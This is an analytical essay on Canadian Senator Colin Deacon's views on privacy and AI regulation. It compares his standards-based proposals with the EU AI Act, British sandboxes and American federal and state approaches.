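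Deacon wants privacy reform first, but Bill C-36 may not take full effect until about 2030, leaving people without its protections for years. That makes it harder to defend waiting to regulate AI. He has not said that AI legislation must wait until then. He could consistently support narrow rules now, such as a duty to tell job applicants when software has ranked them, while Parliament takes longer over a general law. But he hasn't identified which harms are urgent enough to justify such rules.

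### Stricter rules for political parties

Deacon's record on political parties shows that he sometimes wants much stricter law. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal privacy commissioner supports introducing privacy rules for political parties* that neither PIPEDA nor the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions, covers the parties. In 2022 British Columbia's privacy commissioner decided to apply provincial law to them. The Conservatives, Liberals and New Democrats fought the decision in court, and in 2023 the government put a clause into its budget bill declaring that only federal rules applied to parties, although no complete set of federal rules existed.

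In the Senate of Canada's *Budget Implementation Bill, 2023, No. 1* (2023), Deacon called on political parties to follow strong international norms and let people control their own data. When Senator Leo Housakos asked what remedies he proposed, Deacon admitted he did not know. Eight days later, his news page carried his warning that foreign actors could feed voters' information into generative AI tools to interfere in elections (Senator Colin Deacon, 2023). The CCLA (2023) similarly argued in its submission on the budget bill that parties must not escape their responsibility to respect a fundamental right.

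The issue returned in 2026 with Bill C-4, which was mostly about taxes but also applied the federal rules retroactively to May 2000. Each party would write its own privacy policy and could face a penalty only for breaking it. Senator Paula Simons told the Senate that the fines were $50 for a person and $300 for an organisation. Deacon objected that no independent body would review the policies and that parties would not have to report data breaches.

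By then he supported a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Parliament renews it, because it would put the parties "on the clock" to agree on proper rules. According to OpenMedia's *Senate Passes Bill C-4 While Sharply Criticizing Political Parties*, the Senate defeated stronger amendments but adopted a three-year limit. Ground News' *Senate’s amendment for Bill C-4 rejected, government vows to protect Canadians’ privacy* reports that the Commons rejected the limit and the bill became law. Deacon had told senators that a rejection would prove the government was not serious about modernising the parties' rules. The government did promise further privacy measures, so whether he was right depends on whether it keeps that promise.

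Deacon's position on parties is consistent with his support for standards, which rely on independent drafting and certification. The parties write their own rules, and nobody outside checks them. Canada's voluntary code for AI companies would also fail to meet some of these criteria. Solomon said 48 organisations had signed it, but it is not binding.

A sunset clause could also help keep AI law from stagnating, because it would force Parliament to reconsider the rules by a fixed date. But companies could not be sure what rules would follow, and people might lose protection if Parliament missed the deadline. Deacon does not appear to have proposed a sunset clause for AI.

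### Selling AI to the government

When Solomon came before the Senate on 14 April 2026, Deacon asked mainly about helping Canadian AI companies. He said that outside vendors had developed nearly 40 per cent of the federal government's AI systems, and that one in three of these vendor-built systems held Canadians' personal information. Only 19 per cent of the vendors were Canadian and close to 70 per cent were American, with three very large cloud companies making up much of the American share.

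Deacon named no source for these figures. They also count vendors, so they do not measure how much of the government's AI spending goes abroad.

He asked how the government would buy more from emerging Canadian companies that use Canadian infrastructure under Canadian law. The infrastructure matters because a Canadian company may store its data with an American cloud provider. Solomon had told another senator that American law could apply to such data even if it was stored in a data centre in Canada.

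Solomon agreed that Canada had to move "from reliance to resilience". He pointed to the government's "Buy Canadian" policy, faster purchasing through sandboxes, and agreements with Cohere and Coveo, two Canadian AI companies. He also mentioned a $300 million fund that helps small and medium-sized firms pay for computing power. He gave no target for the Canadian share of federal AI contracts.

Deacon replied that the best resource for a business is revenue, not grants or investment. For a scale-up, a government contract brings in money and may also persuade other customers that the product works. A grant can pay for development without showing that anyone wants the result. But if the government buys a product mainly because the seller is Canadian, rather than because the product is good, the sale is much weaker evidence that the product works, and the public may get a worse service.

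Deacon's second question was how Solomon would combine regulatory reform, incentives, purchasing and investment to build momentum in a few areas before expanding to others. Solomon, who had often criticised governments for sprinkling money around, said he wanted to "build pools" by investing where Canada had an advantage. He cited a $700 million computing programme and promised support for companies that could become world leaders. He did not name the areas he would choose or explain how regulatory reform would fit in, and his time ran out as he turned to small businesses.

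When Deacon asked about emerging companies, Solomon spoke repeatedly of backing national "champions". That answer is hard to reconcile with Deacon's complaint that governments have shielded large national companies from competition. Federal AI purchasing could shield these champions too if most contracts go to a few favoured firms and newer ones have no real chance to bid.

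## How do his ideas compare with European and American practice?

Deacon argues that Canada is decades late in using standards to keep its laws current. His 2023 article credited Britain, the European Union and the United States with building standards into their laws long ago. In *A fix for Canada's growing red tape problem*, published in The Globe and Mail in December 2025, he dates the change to the 1980s in Europe, the 1990s in the United States and 2020 in Ontario. That article does not mention AI, and Deacon does not appear to have commented publicly on the EU AI Act, the general AI law that the European Union adopted in 2024.

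Europe and the United States use standards differently, though Deacon groups them together. Since 1985, many European product laws have set only essential safety requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. A product that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the law. The 1995 American statute that Deacon's 2023 article links to requires federal agencies to use outside standards where practical instead of writing their own, but it doesn't guarantee that a company that meets a standard will satisfy a regulation. Deacon's proposal is therefore much closer to European practice.

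Deacon's proposal in his 2025 article may go further than European practice. He wants the Statutory Instruments Act to make standards "how Ottawa will enforce compliance with legislation". In Europe, a company can ignore the standard and prove another way that it has obeyed the law. If a Canadian standard became the only accepted proof, a company with a safer new method would have to wait for a committee to update the standard. Deacon may not intend this, since his earlier proposal left the regulation in place as an alternative.

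He also wants to reform the Standards Council of Canada, the federal corporation that oversees standards development and sells accreditation. He considers doing both a conflict of interest and would remove the commercial side, which he says would bring Canada in line with Australia, Britain and the United States. That would help keep the council's oversight impartial, but it would not give small companies more influence on the committees that write the standards.

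In late 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, Deacon told a panel in Ottawa that the United States was moving much faster than Canada, according to IT Business' *Is Canada's AI potential getting lost in legislative process?* (2023). He was right about the speed, because a president can sign an order without waiting for Congress. But the next president can cancel an order just as quickly, and Donald Trump cancelled Biden's on his first day in office in January 2025. It had lasted less than 15 months, too short for a company to plan around.

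### What does the EU AI Act share with his proposals?

The EU AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as manipulating people subliminally or using biometric data to infer their race. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending and policing. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly face disclosure rules, and most other AI has few or no duties under the Act. Makers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. Deacon has not proposed tiers like these, which are closer to the "high-impact" systems in AIDA.

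The Act's use of standards is much closer to what he wants. Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks, check its data for bias, keep records and let a person oversee the system. These duties are broad, and the company may not know how much checking is enough. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, is supposed to specify this. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a company following it has met the duties it covers, although an authority can still prove otherwise.

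This arrangement suits Deacon's condition that a standard must not reduce public protection, because officials can compare the standard with the Act's duties. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Deacon's plan has no such fallback, though the existing regulation would still apply.

Small companies can file simpler technical documents and face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A startup with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000. But it must meet the same basic requirements as a large competitor, with fewer people to do the work.

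### Sandboxes in Europe and Britain

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. These sandboxes suspend much less of the law than Canada's new exemption power allows. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's advice in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable if the trial injures someone.

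Britain has considered going further. In October 2025 its government asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab" that would temporarily change or switch off some legal requirements for companies testing AI products. If a trial succeeded, the government could make the change permanent. Many sandboxes lack this route from a trial to a better rule.

An existing British scheme for medical AI shows why a company might want a trial. Mills & Reeve's *Government to establish AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes Tortus, whose AI assistant takes notes for doctors. Software that only helps with documentation falls into a lower class of medical device than software that supports diagnosis, and the legislation was not written for products close to the boundary between the two. In the trial, the company can test its assistant while the regulator works out where that boundary should be. The law firm cautions that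 this is "the theory" and reports no results.

### Did late standards delay Europe's rules?

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Late standards were a major cause of the postponement. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and were still working on the standards in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other compliance tools, with the later dates as the latest possible start.

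Late standards were only one cause of the delay. The Commission also blamed countries that had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. European companies had lobbied for a pause, and the Commission wanted to make its digital rules less burdensome in general. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), even the EU's data-protection bodies, which had no commercial reason to want a delay, supported the aim of fixing problems in carrying out the Act. Governments still had to choose to wait, because companies could legally have complied without the standards, though at greater cost and with less certainty.

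Deacon wrote in December 2025 that standards "advance much faster" than any one government's regulators. The EU's experience with its AI Act is awkward for that claim. The EU took a little over three years to turn the Commission's proposal into law, and when Deacon wrote, the standards bodies had spent two and a half years on the details without finishing.

His claim is more convincing about revising a standard than about writing the first one. The charging-station case he cites was easy because accurate meters and standards for them already existed. Engineers can agree on how to test a meter, but a committee writing a standard for hiring software has to decide how much bias is acceptable and how closely a person must supervise the system. These are partly political questions, and giving them to a standards body doesn't make them easier.

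Such a delay would also have different consequences under Deacon's plan. If a new standard for electricity meters is late, the old regulation continues to protect customers. In Europe, late standards helped to postpone the protections. Canada would face a similar problem if it relied on new standards for uses of AI that no existing law covers.

### What has the United States done?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Trump has used executive orders to remove federal rules that he considers barriers to innovation, and his administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have restricted state AI laws, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. State legislatures have introduced more than 1,200 AI proposals.

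Trump signed another executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In the framework that followed, the White House asks Congress to override state laws and to legislate on other subjects, including child protection and the workforce. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology company, points out that the framework is only a recommendation, so Congress would have to pass a law to put it into effect.

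The argument for overriding the states is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says a federal AI law could help consumers as well as industry, but only if it replaces the state laws. Deacon similarly complains about the "mismatched spools of red tape" in Canada's provinces, but his remedy is for governments to adopt common standards and recognise one another's rules. He praises a November 2025 agreement in which most Canadian governments promised to do this for goods.

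Deacon's own test would allow a federal law to override state laws only if it protected people at least as well. Some Democrats want a federal law that does much more. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado senator re-elected in November 2026, would regulate the most advanced models the way governments regulate nuclear weapons and aircraft, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). Regulators approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, so a similar rule for AI would probably require testing before release.

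The US federal government's main contribution to AI standards is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, and NIST can revise it without a new law, which fits Deacon's wish for agility. But it is voluntary, and NIST deliberately didn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow it carefully and reach very different levels of safety, so it could not replace a safety rule under his conditions.

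Texas has combined NIST's framework with binding law. Its AI act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses, such as developing AI intended to encourage self-harm. A company that follows the framework and discovers a violation through its own review has a defence. The act also creates a sandbox in which companies can test AI for up to three years without meeting some other state requirements. The act is perhaps the closest American match to Deacon's ideas, though its bans are narrow and many require proof of a company's intent.

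California instead focuses on the largest developers. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, but they write the plans themselves and the law doesn't require an outside audit. Deacon objected when Canada let political parties write their own privacy policies without independent review, and the same objection would apply to California's law.

### Does regulation make companies less innovative?

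In April 2026, Solomon told the Senate that Europeans feared their safety rules had constrained innovation too much and were talking about rolling them back a little. He was answering a question from Senator Raymonde Saint-Germain about Canada's AI agreements with the EU, just before Deacon asked about purchasing. The remark fairly describes one side of European opinion. It is poor evidence of how the AI Act's high-risk duties affect innovation, because they did not yet apply, although companies may have changed their plans in anticipation.

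European officials also disagreed among themselves. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said he would not tell Canada what to do, but that Europe was continuing to regulate (meadowlakeNOW, *EU won’t ‘lecture’ Canada as it pushes ahead with tech, AI regulation*, 2025).

In *The Timidity Danger in AI Regulation*, Schwanen (2025) argues against precaution. He is a senior vice-president of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, but the views are his own because the institute takes no positions on policy. Schwanen thinks that detailed precautionary rules assume regulators already know who will cause which harms, and how. He wants regulators to prohibit clearly defined harms, such as price-fixing by AI systems, and leave companies room to experiment. His model is Canadian banking regulation, which relies on broad principles.

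This is close to Deacon's preference for rules about outcomes. This approach works best where a regulator can detect the harm and remedy it afterwards. Discrimination by hiring software is hard to detect, and a court cannot undo a death, so some rules have to apply in advance. Schwanen also does not measure how much precaution has reduced innovation.

Matthew da Mota, a researcher on AI governance, told MPs that much of the evidence contradicts the idea that regulation kills innovation, or at least shows that the question is far more complicated. In the testimony on openparliament.ca, he pointed to the AI Act's bans on manipulation and racial categorisation, and said it was worrying that companies would call such rules too burdensome. But most companies could easily accept those bans, and the paperwork for legitimate high-risk products is likely to cost them much more. Da Mota named no studies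 in this answer, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

The economist Avi Goldfarb told MPs in November 2023 that there was plenty of evidence that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had reduced innovation where authorities enforced it. He said it had hurt European software companies relative to American ones and helped the largest companies, particularly in advertising technology (openparliament.ca). This is a problem for Deacon because he expects stronger privacy law to make Canada more competitive and objects to rules that favour large companies.

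Daniel Therrien, Canada's former privacy commissioner, disagreed. He told MPs that Germany, South Korea and Singapore have strong privacy laws and innovative economies (openparliament.ca). His examples show that a country can have both, but those countries might have been more innovative with weaker laws. Goldfarb's claim is about the effect of one law, so it bears more directly on the question. It still doesn't show that every privacy law would have the same effect. A country may also reasonably give up some innovation to protect people's privacy. Deacon would need to explain how Canada's law could avoid helping the largest firms.

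### Should a small exporting country write its own rules?

A Canadian company that sells AI in Europe has to follow European rules whatever Parliament does. Suppose it costs $100,000 to document and test a product for one set of rules. If Canada required a different set of tests at the same cost, the company would pay $200,000 to sell in both places. That would be 20% of revenue for a company that makes $1 million a year and 0.02% for one that makes $1 billion.

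In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that Canada should avoid a comprehensive AI regime of its own. Its market is too small to make other countries copy its rules, and 85 per cent of its technology firms have fewer than ten employees. They want Canada to negotiate shared documents, joint sandboxes and mutual recognition, in which one country accepts tests done for another. They would keep Canadian rules for matters such as online harms, Indigenous data rights, French-language obligations and banking.

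They also report that only a third of the high-potential startups that Canadians launched in 2024 kept their headquarters in Canada. This is weak evidence about the effects of AI regulation, because Canada had no AI law and founders often move to find investors and customers. They describe the EU AI Act as fully in force, but its high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so many of the costs they expect are still to come.

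Mutual recognition would also help some companies less than it seems. Under the AI Act, makers of hiring and lending software generally assess their own products, so there is often no outside test for another country to accept. These companies would gain more if Canada and Europe required the same documents. An international standard might not be enough either. The European standards bodies began writing a separate quality-management standard for AI because the existing international one did not cover everything the Act requires.

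Deacon and Fay argued in 2023 that Canada should coordinate with other countries without simply following them. If Canada copied the EU AI Act, it would adopt Europe's mistakes and have to decide whether to change its law each time Europe did. Its own rules could address Canadian problems sooner and might give Canadian firms a reputation for trustworthy AI.

His proposal for recognising standards offers a compromise. Parliament would first have to pass a law setting the protection Canadians should have. Cabinet could then accept a European or international standard wherever it provided at least that much, and a company could reuse most of its European paperwork in Canada. Canada would need separate requirements only where the foreign standard fell short.
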